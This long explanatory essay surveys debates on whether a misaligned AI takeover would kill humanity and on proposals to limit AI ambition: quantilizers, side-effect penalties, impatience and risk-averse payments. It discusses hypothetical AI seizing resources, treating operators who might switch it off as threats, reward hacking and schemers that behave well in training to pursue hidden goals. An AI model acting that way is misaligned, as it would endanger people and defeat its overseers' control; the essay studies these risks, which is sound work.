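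Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee anyone a living, either. If a machine can do someone's job on 10 watts, an indifferent employer will pay at most 10 watts' worth for the work, but the worker needs 100 watts in food alone. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out that no law of economics ensures enough jobs for everyone or high enough wages. People may keep some work as entertainers, athletes or companions because other people prefer humans in those roles, but an indifferent AI system wouldn't share that preference.

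Horses had this problem after cars and tractors arrived, as *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* discusses. According to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a mature American farm horse ate the output of about three acres of cropland a year. From 1880 to 1920, farm horses and mules ate the crops from roughly 22% of the country's harvested cropland. Tractors let farmers use that land to grow food and fibre for people instead. The cropland used to feed horses and mules fell from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960.

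The number of horses and mules on American farms also fell, from almost 26 million in 1920 to less than 3.4 million in 1958, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959). About 49% of those that disappeared from farms in 1956 became animal food, mostly for cats and dogs.

Some horses survived because people liked them. In 1956, about 15% of the horses and mules still on farms did no farm work, though some carried riders. In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares uses the surviving horses to argue that people would be safe with an AI system that preferred having them around to whatever it could build from their atoms. He expects a sufficiently capable system without that preference to take people apart and make better trading partners out of them.

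Unlike horses, people own property, so they could live on rent for as long as AI systems respected their ownership. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought AI systems might well do so, since killing people for their atoms would mean fighting them, breaking the law and alarming other AI systems, all for materials that are easy to get elsewhere. This protects people only while somebody can still make killing them difficult or risky for the AI system.

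### The case for slight care

If people have nothing to sell and no way to fight back, their survival depends on the system's preferences. Christiano thinks it could easily have at least a slight preference for their survival. He expects minds to form preferences in messy ways and suspects that most don't end up with simple, coherent preferences. An AI system would have dealt with the civilization that created it, which might once have looked like an important player, and he sees many ways this could leave the system with a slight preference about people.

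He also points to how people behave. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that to protect the environment, or even to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano can imagine evidence that lowers the chance of an AI system caring slightly about humans to 50%, but not to 10%. An AI system could also dislike people, which he counts among the dangers.

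Humans are only one example of an intelligent species, but Christiano thinks they provide some evidence about how an AI might behave. Evolution did not select people for kindness to creatures that can do nothing for them, yet he estimates that people would give more than a millionth of their resources to such creatures. Developers train AI systems to imitate people and to seem kind to them, and he sees no good reason to think this training is much less likely than evolution to produce a trace of kindness.

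Soares accepts that an AI system might well care a tiny amount about something like humans, but he doubts that this would keep actual humans alive. People who set out to preserve nature might end up changing it deeply, for example to stop wild animals from suffering. An AI system that valued humans in the same way might replace them with an improved imitation, which Soares counts as killing them.

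This is why he considers slight care almost as hard to instil as full alignment. In his view the difficulty is in getting the system to care about the right thing at all, and caring about it only weakly doesn't make that any easier. He and Yudkowsky develop the point in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the supplement to their 2025 book. Suppose an AI system picks up a preference for "free people getting what they want" as one of a billion preferences. They think its other preferences would probably distort this one, and that the phrase has many possible readings anyway:

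- The system grants every wish within a small energy budget, until somebody wishes for the end of humanity.
- It holds people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts nearly all living things as people and builds a paradise for nematodes (tiny worms), because they are the most numerous animals.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They expect reality to be stranger, and their best guess is that AI systems won't pick up preferences from their surroundings in this way.

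Christiano thinks Soares makes the target sound much smaller than it is. Someone trying to help a weaker species will normally try something else if its members object that the help is about as bad as murder. An AI system wouldn't need a complete theory of human welfare to notice that people don't want to die. Soares replied that people's preferences aren't very consistent, so they could agree to each step along a path and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start.

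That is a good reason to doubt that slight care would lead to a good future, but a weaker reason to expect extinction, because in most of the examples that Yudkowsky and Soares give, people stay alive in a bad world. Soares said the debate had made him somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned system would keep existing people alive and warp them rather than kill them.

### Slight preferences and small shares

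Even an AI system that cares about the right people might not give up anything for them. A reader of Greenblatt's notes on deaths from AI takeover gave the example of someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. That person spends their whole fruit budget on peaches rather than setting aside 1% for apples.

Suppose sparing humanity means giving up one galaxy out of a billion. The galaxy is a tiny share of the total, but it may contain 100 billion stars. A system that valued humanity's survival as much as a million stars would still choose the galaxy, which is worth 100,000 times as much to it.

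Greenblatt replied that by "slight care" he means being willing to give up a small fraction of one's resources, however large they are. He agrees that a system that cares only about how matter ends up arranged might not spare anyone. But he thinks that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, and that AI systems could have similar preferences.

The reader agreed that this describes people, and groups that have to share resources between competing interests, but thought it a poor description of systems produced by reinforcement learning. Much of the case for slight care depends on who is right. Christiano's examples of human spending show that people set aside small shares for minor concerns, but not that an AI system would do the same once each share was worth a galaxy.

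### Payment from far away

An AI system might spare humans if it expected someone else to pay for their survival. If it expanded through space, it could meet aliens who valued people, so it might keep some to sell. Soares finds it plausible that an AI system would save people's brain states and sell them to alien trading partners.

Some researchers think two sides could trade without ever making contact. In acausal trade, each side predicts what the other would do, and keeps its half of the bargain because it expects the other to do the same. Christiano suggests that people who had kept control of their AI could simulate AI systems that wrongly believed they had won a war against humanity, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. A system that really had won couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations. If sparing people used up a billionth of everything within reach, a one-in-a-million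 chance of gaining a thousandth of everything would make up for that.

However, other distant parties may offer rewards for something else. One of Greenblatt's commenters compared the argument to Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God in case he exists. That wager runs into difficulty if there could be many gods with different demands. A buyer who was only curious about humans might settle for recordings of their brains that nobody ever runs. The same commenter noted that an AI system could sell recordings to more kinds of buyers, so it might prefer recordings to living people.

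### How many people would die?

In 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AI systems take over, about 50% of the people then alive will die on average, and the chance of human extinction is about 25%. He also counts people as dead if the AI system changes them beyond recognition, or turns them into whole-brain emulations, in a way they wouldn't accept even on reflection. He counts it as extinction if the takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years.

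| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | A 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction; about 30% die on average |
| AI systems that want to kill people, or do something just as bad to them | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% die on average |
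| All causes | About 25% | About 50% die on average |

For industrial growth, Greenblatt starts with an 85% chance that the AI systems have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because of trade. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. He thinks the AI systems might be impatient, might be racing each other, or might never get around to keeping people alive, as people and organisations seldom do a good job on very minor priorities. This leaves about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68).

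He thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that the systems put a weight of more than one part in a thousand on keeping people alive, which would probably overcome most of these obstacles. The systems might also not want to expand quickly. These two possibilities lower his estimate of the chance that industry kills a large share of people to about 25%. The 30% average consists of 15 percentage points from extinction, about 7 from cases where a large share of people die but some survive, and about 7 from cases with fewer deaths.

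The 85% chance that AI systems would care at least slightly about people matters most, because Greenblatt thinks that AI systems with all the power and no motive to spare people would kill everyone. A reader on Redwood's site put that chance at no more than 10–15%, including care that comes from trade. Using 15% instead raises the chance of extinction to at least 85%.

The 85% seems to depend heavily on trade with distant parties. In later comments on the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt gave a 35% chance that AI systems would, for their own reasons, care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would lead them to spend that much, provided they care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

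If those two chances were independent and the conditions held, there would be an 84% chance that at least one motive was present. Greenblatt accepts that they are linked, which lowers the figure. Someone who gives no weight to distant trade is left with a 35% chance of a motive, and would have to estimate the chance of extinction at about 65% or more.

The total death toll also depends heavily on how many people die in the takeover itself. Greenblatt thinks the takeover could kill almost nobody or more than half of humanity, and that it would kill more people if the AI systems were weaker. On his figures, a person has roughly a 70% chance of surviving industrial growth, a 75% chance of surviving the takeover and a 95% chance of escaping systems that want to kill people. Multiplying these gives about a 50% chance of surviving all three. If the takeover killed nobody, about a third of people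 would still die from the other two causes. If it killed three-quarters of humanity, over 80% of people would die in total.

Greenblatt has since become less optimistic. In the comments, he estimated about a 35% chance that rapid industrial growth kills more than half of humanity or does something similarly bad to them, and about a 25% chance of an outcome that is effectively extinction.

### What the argument is about

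Christiano estimates that an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He criticised Soares for not explaining why the chance is that high rather than 1%, but he also thought Soares was far too confident.

Soares was defending only the claim that a wholly indifferent system would kill people. He left open the possibility that humanity would get a small future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid converted into a computer. Much of his dispute with Christiano is about how likely such indifference is.

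Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from the supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone if people rush to build systems smarter than humans. They say the book's title doesn't express complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

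None of the four, Greenblatt, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks a takeover would be acceptable if people survived it. Greenblatt expects that the survivors would be powerless and that the future would probably be much worse. He doubts that people should act very differently if the chance of extinction after a takeover were 90% rather than 10%. Christiano says the chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and that he also cares about humanity building a flourishing civilization. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people living on in a "terrarium" while AI systems used up everything else would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale.

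Carl Shulman, a researcher who largely agrees with Christiano, argued that honesty still requires describing the chance of death accurately. Most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He thought that if AI systems probably wouldn't kill everyone, claiming that they almost certainly would could frighten people into supporting a cause they would otherwise care less about. He compared this to climate activists falsely claiming that missing an emissions target would soon kill everyone on Earth.

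Soares denied misleading anyone. But another exchange with Christiano somewhat persuaded him that he should mention the possibility that AI systems would store people's brain states and run them later. He considered adding a footnote explaining that when he says he expects everyone to die, he doesn't necessarily mean that nobody will ever simulate them afterward.

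## Would a limited goal avoid the problem?

An AI system whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips would fall at least slightly short of it by leaving Earth alone, but a system whose goal is to make only a million paperclips might lose nothing. If developers can give AI systems limited goals like this, the systems may no longer have this reason to take what humans need.

Suppose a factory owner can give a system one of three instructions:

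| Instruction | Does more material help? | Does more checking help? | How long are people a threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make as many paperclips as possible | Always | Yes, but making more usually helps more | For as long as they exist |
| Make exactly a million | Only up to about a tonne of steel | Always, unless checking has a cost | For as long as they could spoil the result |
| Make a million by Friday, using only this factory | Only if it is already in the factory | Until Friday | Until Friday |

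Under the last instruction, taking steel from elsewhere counts as failure, and nothing the system does next week can change whether it succeeded. The system still has some reason to treat an operator as a threat, because the operator might switch the machines off on Wednesday, and it can lock the doors without using anything from outside. The wording is also ambiguous, since an email from the factory's computer that persuades a supplier to send steel may or may not count as using only the factory.

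*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that extra options don't always raise the best score an agent can expect. If an agent has a finite goal, taking a whole planet may add nothing to that score, and then even the slightest drawback to taking it is reason enough to leave it alone.

### Can an agent be sure it has finished?

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that an agent with a finite goal may still never have a reason to stop working. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary for an online reading group, illustrates this with an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Even after it seems to have made them, it might have miscounted, or its memory of making them might be false, so becoming more certain is always worth more to it than stopping. The agent keeps building equipment to reduce its doubt, which never reaches zero. Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion.

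Whether the agent goes on checking depends on a simple comparison. More effort is worthwhile when:

increase in the chance of success × value of success > cost of the effort

Suppose success is worth a million points, and each round of checking cuts the chance of failure to a tenth of what it was. If checking is free, the agent never stops. If each round costs 50 points, it stops after two:

| Chance of success | Gain from the round | Worth 50 points? |
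|---|---|---|
| 99.9% to 99.99% | 900 points | Yes |
| 99.99% to 99.999% | 90 points | Yes |
| 99.999% to 99.9999% | 9 points | No |

Even a small downside to checking greatly limits how much of it the agent does. If success were worth a thousand times as much, the agent would do only three more rounds. The numbers also depend on checking continuing to work, but an agent that doubts its own senses may learn little by counting the paperclips again.

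Seizing resources can also backfire. An agent that is already 99.9% sure of success can gain at most 0.1 percentage points. If seizing a power station to run more checks carries a 1% risk that people fight back and destroy the paperclips, the agent does better to leave the power station alone. This protects people only while the risk of a backlash exceeds the doubt the extra checks would remove. A system that could overpower everyone almost without risk would need some other reason to stop, such as a penalty for effort.

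Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI system with a limited goal would usually still find a reason to keep using resources. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the supplement to their book, they point out that a person's need for oxygen is easy to satisfy, but their wish to make the world better may not be. Someone with both will always want more of something. An AI system with many preferences would keep going if just one of them could never be fully satisfied, or if it could never be sure it had satisfied one. Even a system that only wanted a particular car to be red could spend extra energy confirming the colour and defending the car against anyone who might repaint it.

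A single preference that can never be fully satisfied is enough to make a system want more resources. Its other preferences also affect what it does to get them. A system with a hundred preferences is more likely to have one that can never be fully satisfied, but also more likely to have one that stripping the planet would violate.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a system can still be lethal even if its goals can be fully satisfied. It might be content with a few solar systems and start with ours, because its factories are on Earth. It could also still regard humans as a threat once it has everything it wants.

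### Would a system that does just enough stay that way?

One of Yudkowsky's three further replies to people who hope for an easygoing superintelligence is that training on harder problems rewards persistence. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he compares such a system to the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn without any emotion. A version that gave away a pawn or two once its win was secure could be built, but it wouldn't be simpler, because the same general search that wins games also leads the program to contest every pawn. He expects similar persistence when developers reward a language model for chains of reasoning that reach correct answers, because this also rewards noticing errors and trying another route.

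The chess example also supports the other side, though. Stockfish is extremely persistent in pursuing a win, but it searches only over chess moves and stops searching when its time runs out. It is unclear whether limits like these would hold for a real-world task, where the available actions include hiring help and buying more computers.

Yudkowsky doubts that a limited goal would avoid the problem, partly because he thinks unlimited goals are simpler. Limiting a goal in space, time and effort takes extra machinery that a goal covering everything the system knows about doesn't need. If training produces a jumble of a hundred goals, he expects at least one to lack those limits.

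Another of his replies concerns satisficers, agents that accept any option above some threshold instead of looking for the best. A satisficer could do its job by building a maximizer, since that option also passes the threshold. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a very lazy person who might create a hard-working servant to avoid work, if doing so were easy. Similarly, a lazy AI system would not object to removing its own laziness if that were easy.

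This shows that preferring less effort doesn't by itself rule out the dangerous option, but a satisficer may have many other ways to meet its threshold. Making a million paperclips with an existing paperclip machine takes less work than designing a new mind. But on a task that no existing tool can do, building a more capable agent might be the easiest way to succeed.

The last reply is that developers would replace an AI that did too little. Yudkowsky writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, also from the supplement, points out that when models acted a bit lazy, AI companies retrained them to push harder. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers could penalise a system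 for overdoing things, but they predict that this would be a superficial fix that would fail by the time the system was capable enough to cure cancer.

Commercial pressure favours systems that finish difficult work, but it doesn't favour every kind of excess. A customer who wants a bug fixed doesn't want the system to rent a data centre to make sure the fix works. Companies therefore have reason to train for both persistence and staying within a budget. The prediction about a surface patch concerns which of these lessons would hold in a much more powerful system.

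### Proposals for building in a limit

Researchers have tried to limit ambition directly. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from its better options instead of taking the best. The abstract of her paper, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), illustrates the need for one with the example of a maximizer whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not that causes a crash.

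A quantilizer starts with a source of actions that people trust, such as records of what human traders do. It ranks those actions by how well they should serve the goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction, *q*. With *q* set to 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the source. If one human action in a million would cause a catastrophe, the chance that the quantilizer picks such an action is at most 1 in 10,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drawing an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. A random draw is probably safe, while an agent that searched hard for the apple with the highest score might end up choosing among only bad ones.

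The protection weakens over many choices. An agent that took a 1-in-10,000 risk 10,000 times would have about a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. The protection also weakens as the goal gets harder. If only one trusted action in a billion would achieve the goal, *q* has to be about one in a billion to make success likely, and a catastrophic action can then become a billion times as likely as before. The guarantee is useful only if catastrophes are much rarer than successes in the trusted source. That might be true of plans by human engineers but false of plans drawn from a formal language. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where a trusted source would come from.

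Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects satisficers and quantilizers because they restrict a system's planning on every task, including harmless ones. Developers do use a related technique when they generate several answers and choose among them. Best-of-*N* takes the answer with the highest score, which can select an answer that scores well without being good. Soft best-of-*N* makes high-scoring answers more likely to be chosen but doesn't always take the top one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents soft best-of-*N* as a principled hedge against this problem, though developers must tune both the number of answers and how strongly to favour high scores.

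*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested how much soft selection helps a robot-control model. The model completed tasks safely 43.8% of the time when it acted without choosing among candidates. Soft selection among 75 candidate actions raised that rate by 8 to 9 percentage points at good settings, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No single setting was best for both safety and avoiding violations under every kind of scoring error.

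Limiting a model during training is also different from limiting it when it acts. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trained a language model to stay close to a trusted reference model, then trained it further with rewards on maths problems. In theory, the versions held closest to the reference should have exploited flaws in the reward least, but they exploited them most. The result comes from one 14-billion-parameter model on one kind of task, but it is the pattern Yudkowsky and Soares would expect from a superficial fix.

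#### Penalties for side effects

A different approach leaves the goal alone and charges the agent for changing other things. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two versions. Relative reachability penalises an agent for making desirable states harder to reach, which discourages irreversible damage. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner developed alongside his theorems on power-seeking, gives the agent a list of additional goals and penalises any large change in how well it could achieve them:

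adjusted score = task score − λ × average change in ability to achieve the other goals

The penalty applies to smashing a vase, which lowers the agent's ability to do anything that needs the vase. It also applies to seizing a power station, which raises the agent's ability to do almost everything. Power is useful for almost any goal (instrumental convergence), which gives the agent a reason to seek it but also makes power-seeking easy to detect in this scheme.

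The weight of the penalty, λ, is hard to choose. The agent ignores side effects if λ is too low and does nothing if it is too high. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts as the agent works, which gives formal guarantees about how often the agent breaks the limits. But no adjustment can remove the underlying problem that some goals consist of large effects. Curing cancer changes many things, and a penalty that doesn't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones also discourages the cure.

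*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) measured a small version of this trade-off. AI agents received requests for favours, including traps that could harm an absent team. A penalty for such harm cut the share of trap favours that caused it from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the improvement came from helping less. By contrast, the results suggest that automatic reports of errors the agents had caused let them keep helping while choosing safer ways to do it.

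#### Narrow services

Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get superhuman work from many narrow AI services without building one general agent. In an example from Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, several services would each solve some kinds of AI research problem, and human researchers would combine the results. Each service would have something like the Friday instruction, with a defined job and a fixed set of tools.

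Drexler's plan doesn't stop anyone from building the general agent. He assumes that somebody eventually will, and hopes that by then there will be enough superintelligent services to help people defend themselves.

Developers can also limit how far ahead a system has reason to plan. DeepMind's report describes a coding agent that first writes tests and then writes code to pass them. If training rewards the agent for passing, it can learn to write easy tests. In a 2025 experiment, Farquhar and colleagues instead rewarded each step according to whether an overseer approved of it, and ignored what happened later. This avoided the multi-step cheating. But an agent trained this way might never learn to carry out long plans that its overseer wouldn't have thought of or recognised as good.

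### Small payments and impatience

Some newer proposals accept that a system may end up with bad goals and try to limit how much it would risk for them. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training systems so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. In its main example, the value of having *w* dollars is:

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*)

This never exceeds 1, so the whole universe is worth hardly more than a few hundred dollars. If such a system thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that people have a 51% chance of honouring a promise to pay it, a promise of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. A system that valued every dollar equally would demand more than half the universe.

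The proposal fails when the system thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay it. If it puts those chances at 99.9% and 99%, no payment is large enough to dissuade it. Bostrom's certainty argument applies here too, because a system with a limited goal still prefers the surer way to achieve it. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts this limit and proposes paying earlier systems to reveal their bad goals or help with safety research.

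Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* similarly argues for giving AI systems harmless things they want, such as a high score, so they have less reason to fight for them. It compares this to feeding hungry people, who might otherwise steal. But if a system also has a small ambition for power, satisfying everything else leaves that ambition as its main unmet desire. Redwood Research doesn't expect the method to keep working once AI systems are vastly more powerful than people.

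Making a system impatient also limits its ambition. In *We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs*, a commenter suggests giving a system the goal of keeping a tungsten cube on the desk of Dario (presumably Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic), with each year counting about 21% less than the year before. Half of all the value the system could ever get would then come in the first three years. A galaxy it could use only after a century would be worth about a ten-billionth as much as one it could use today.

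As Greenblatt notes in his Redwood Research post on deaths from AI takeover, most kinds of impatience make a takeover less attractive and a deal with humans more so, especially if much of the value would be gone before the takeover was complete. But an impatient system also sacrifices more by waiting for humans. At the cube's discount rate, a month's delay loses about 1.9% of the value of everything that comes after it. A patient system loses less than a billionth. A system that values human survival at a millionth of its total would therefore accept the delay if it were patient and refuse it if it were impatient. So an impatient system is less likely to take over, but people are more likely to die if it does.

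### Can a limited system do something ambitious?

Fast whole-brain emulation is already a finite goal, like making a million paperclips, because one working copy of one brain would be enough. The argument needs only a goal hard enough that more resources would meaningfully raise the chance of success, even if the goal can't absorb endless resources.

A penalty on effort is less effective in that case. Suppose an emulation project has a 40% chance of success with one modest share of resources and a 50% chance with two, and that success is again worth a million points. The second share adds an expected 100,000 points, so the 50-point penalty that stopped the paperclip checks would have no effect. Developers could set the penalty at 200,000 points per share, and the system would then use one share and accept a 60% chance of failure. But developers who badly wanted the emulation would have a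 reason to lower the penalty.

So the dispute is mainly about how much less people could achieve with such limits in place. DeepMind's report argues that work such as inventing cures and fixing climate change needs deep expertise but rarely full autonomy, so keeping people in charge of well-defined tasks "arguably doesn't leave too much value on the table". People might divide up brain emulation this way, with one AI service improving the scanners, another tracing neurons in the images, and human scientists deciding what to try next.

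Yudkowsky thinks problems like curing cancer and ageing require the tenacity of a whole research community, and that an easygoing system couldn't solve them. Drexler's approach partly answers this by leaving the tenacity to human researchers, who care about what happens to their neighbours. This approach would be slower because every difficult decision would have to wait for a person, so anyone who automated those decisions could finish first.

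## Are trained AI systems anything like randomly chosen plans?

Bensinger's argument about plans applies to real AI systems only if they resemble randomly chosen plans in the ways that matter. He predicts in his post for MIRI that they will, because he thinks companies are building powerful general search processes rather than friendly humans made of silicon.

He thinks this applies even to systems that learn by imitating people. A program could predict what people will write without being anything like a person, just as a weather model can predict clouds without being a cloud. In his view, human plans tend to be safe because of complicated machinery in the human brain, and developers couldn't give an AI system that machinery just by raising it like a child. They would have to copy it in detail or invent something else that does the same job.

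The comparison with clouds shows that a good predictor can work very differently from the thing it predicts. But unlike a weather model, which doesn't produce rain, a language model that predicts human writing also produces that writing. A reader of Bensinger's post suggested asking such a system how a human would carry out a task, then following that plan. Bensinger would need to explain why plans made this way are dangerous, and they are a very different set from all the plans that would work.

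This suggestion is most useful for tasks people already know how to do. Nobody knows how to build a fast whole-brain emulation, so a system that accurately imitated a person trying to build one might well fail too. To get further, developers would probably have to reward the system for results, and it would then no longer simply be imitating people.

### Does training draw at random?

A neural network contains many adjustable values called weights. Training usually starts with random weights. It measures the network's error on some examples, nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The standard method is called stochastic gradient descent. A large network can usually fit its training examples with a huge number of different weight settings, and these can produce very different behavior on new examples.

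Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who is sceptical of arguments like Bensinger's, replied on Twitter that training is nothing like drawing at random from all the settings that fit the data. He cited *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks* (Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2021), which studies a very simple kind of network. Each weight the network learns is either 1 or −1, and the network has to reproduce the answers of a simpler hidden network.

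Baldassi and colleagues found that most settings that fit the training data perfectly are isolated from each other and do poorly on new examples. Exponentially fewer lie in wide regions full of similar solutions and do well on new examples, but efficient training methods find these.

One reader thought this changed less than Pope suggested, because training could still be a random draw that favours wide regions. Pope would then need to show that favouring them makes lethal systems less likely. Another reader noted that Bensinger's thought experiment never assumed an even draw, since it gives shorter plans more weight.

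Pope answered that we can describe any training process as a random draw from some distribution. We can't infer anything about danger from that description until someone specifies the distribution and explains how it differs from the one human learning produces.

Which distribution training draws from is an empirical question. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that randomly chosen weights would land in the region around a trained network's weights where its behaviour stays about the same. To measure that region, they moved away from the trained weights in many directions and checked how far they could go before the behaviour changed noticeably. For a small language model with 31 million weights, they put the chance at about one in 10^360,000,000.

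They also found that networks that do badly on new examples take up less room than networks that do well. This fits what they call the volume hypothesis, the idea that simple behaviour takes up more room and that training tends to end up where there is more room. If so, training is somewhat like a random draw that strongly favours simple behaviour, though they think the match probably isn't exact.

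Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared training with a random draw directly. They used small image-recognition networks whose weights are all 1 or −1. Among the networks that classified every training image correctly, they estimated how well a typical one would do on new images. These are the results for their basic network on handwritten digits, where guessing would be right 10% of the time:

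| Training images | Random draw: accuracy on new images | Gradient descent: accuracy on new images | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap narrowed in most of their other comparisons too. Pakman and colleagues conclude that training finds unusually good networks when data is scarce, but that its advantage over a random draw generally shrinks as the amount of data grows. They caution that they weren't trying to model large modern systems.

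These results show that Pope is right that training can do much better than an even draw. But even a random draw is much less erratic than it sounds, since a randomly chosen network that fits 600 images gets three-quarters of new ones right. The experiments only measure accuracy on new examples of a familiar kind, so we can't infer from them what a capable system would do with power it never had in training.

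### Are people a counterexample?

Pope also used Bensinger's point about human plans to argue against him. Evolution searched for brains that worked, and those brains search for plans. If searches within searches tend to produce something like random plans, human plans should look random too, but Bensinger himself says they don't. Another reader agreed that this is at least slight evidence against the claim, because people aren't reliably ambitious and hungry for power, and if they were, that would be a reason to expect the same of a superintelligence.

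A defender of Bensinger suggested restating his argument. In this version, human plans have unusual features that come from human biology and culture. Large neural networks lack those features, so their plans will differ from human plans far more than any two people's plans differ from each other. Instrumental convergence then makes that difference dangerous.

Pope doubted that the difference is so large. He noted that people's brains differ too, yet people aren't complete aliens to each other. Even split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, don't end up with alien values. He also thought that networks pick up some human habits of learning when they learn from human data.

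Jacob Cannell has long argued that brains and neural networks learn in essentially the same way. He thinks language models and human brains end up with very similar internal models because they learn from much the same data with similar objectives. Engineers often copy what one network has learned by training another on its outputs, which is called distillation. Cannell regards training on human writing as distillation from human brains. He wrote that intelligent aliens from another planet would obviously be stranger than today's language models.

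When a critic asked for evidence that neural networks work internally like brains, Cannell pointed to more than a decade of research comparing networks with parts of the brain. He accepted that the biggest language models were already somewhat different, more like a human cortex that had trained for thousands of years.

Researchers can measure whether a network represents language as a brain does. But a close match would show only how the network understands the world, not what it would do with that understanding. A fraudster, for example, may understand loneliness as well as a nurse does. Cannell's argument gives more reason to expect a language model to know what people value than to expect it to share those values.

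Human learning isn't entirely reassuring on this point. One participant in the debate noted that part of the human brain learns by getting better at predicting what the eyes will see, yet hardly anyone considers good visual predictions a central purpose in life. If people's goals can differ from the signals that trained their brains, an AI system's goals might also differ from its training signals.

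#### Who has to prove what?

The defender who restated Bensinger's argument thought the burden of proof falls on anyone who says things will probably be fine. There is a good case for this as a safety rule, since regulators don't approve a drug just because nobody has proved that it kills patients.

But regulators can reject an untested drug without believing that it would probably kill everyone who took it. Bensinger claims that disaster is very likely, and ignorance about training doesn't establish that. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, makes a similar complaint about their claim that current training methods will produce AI systems with alien preferences. It objects that they support this claim with an analogy to evolution rather than a theory that data could refute.

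### Counting the ways to go wrong

In an older online debate, a critic replied to the claim that almost any goal would make a very powerful AI system catastrophic by saying that almost any randomly chosen computer program crashes, too. The programs people use mostly work, because someone wrote them for a purpose and tested them.

Others answered that most programs do crash at first, but programmers fix them before release, so users never see the crashes. But developers might not get a second attempt with an AI system that tries to take over the first time it runs. The critic expected early systems to be too weak for that, which would leave time to build better tests and use trustworthy systems to watch new ones. The two sides therefore disagree about whether developers will see the dangerous failures while they can still correct them.

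More recent arguments focus on schemers, AI systems that behave well in training only because this helps them pursue some other goal later. In a report on scheming, Carlsmith set out the counting argument for expecting them. A non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, but a schemer could earn high reward with almost any long-term goal, because it would behave well in training regardless. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

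Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn (*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, 2024). In one of their examples, a network learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trains on only 992 problems. The number of ways to answer all 100 million problems while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these ways get nearly every other problem wrong, but the network still learns to solve problems it hasn't seen.

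Training can also reach the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately rewarded networks for failing on new examples. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data but got less than 53% of new cases right, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training found a network that got 98.5% right, even though bad networks were all around it.

Belrose and Pope think the mistake is to treat every possibility as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. A triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the edge, and a random straight line joins two points on the circle. The puzzle is to work out how likely the line is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

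| How to choose the line at random | Chance that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Pick both ends at random on the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the line at right angles to it | 1/2 |
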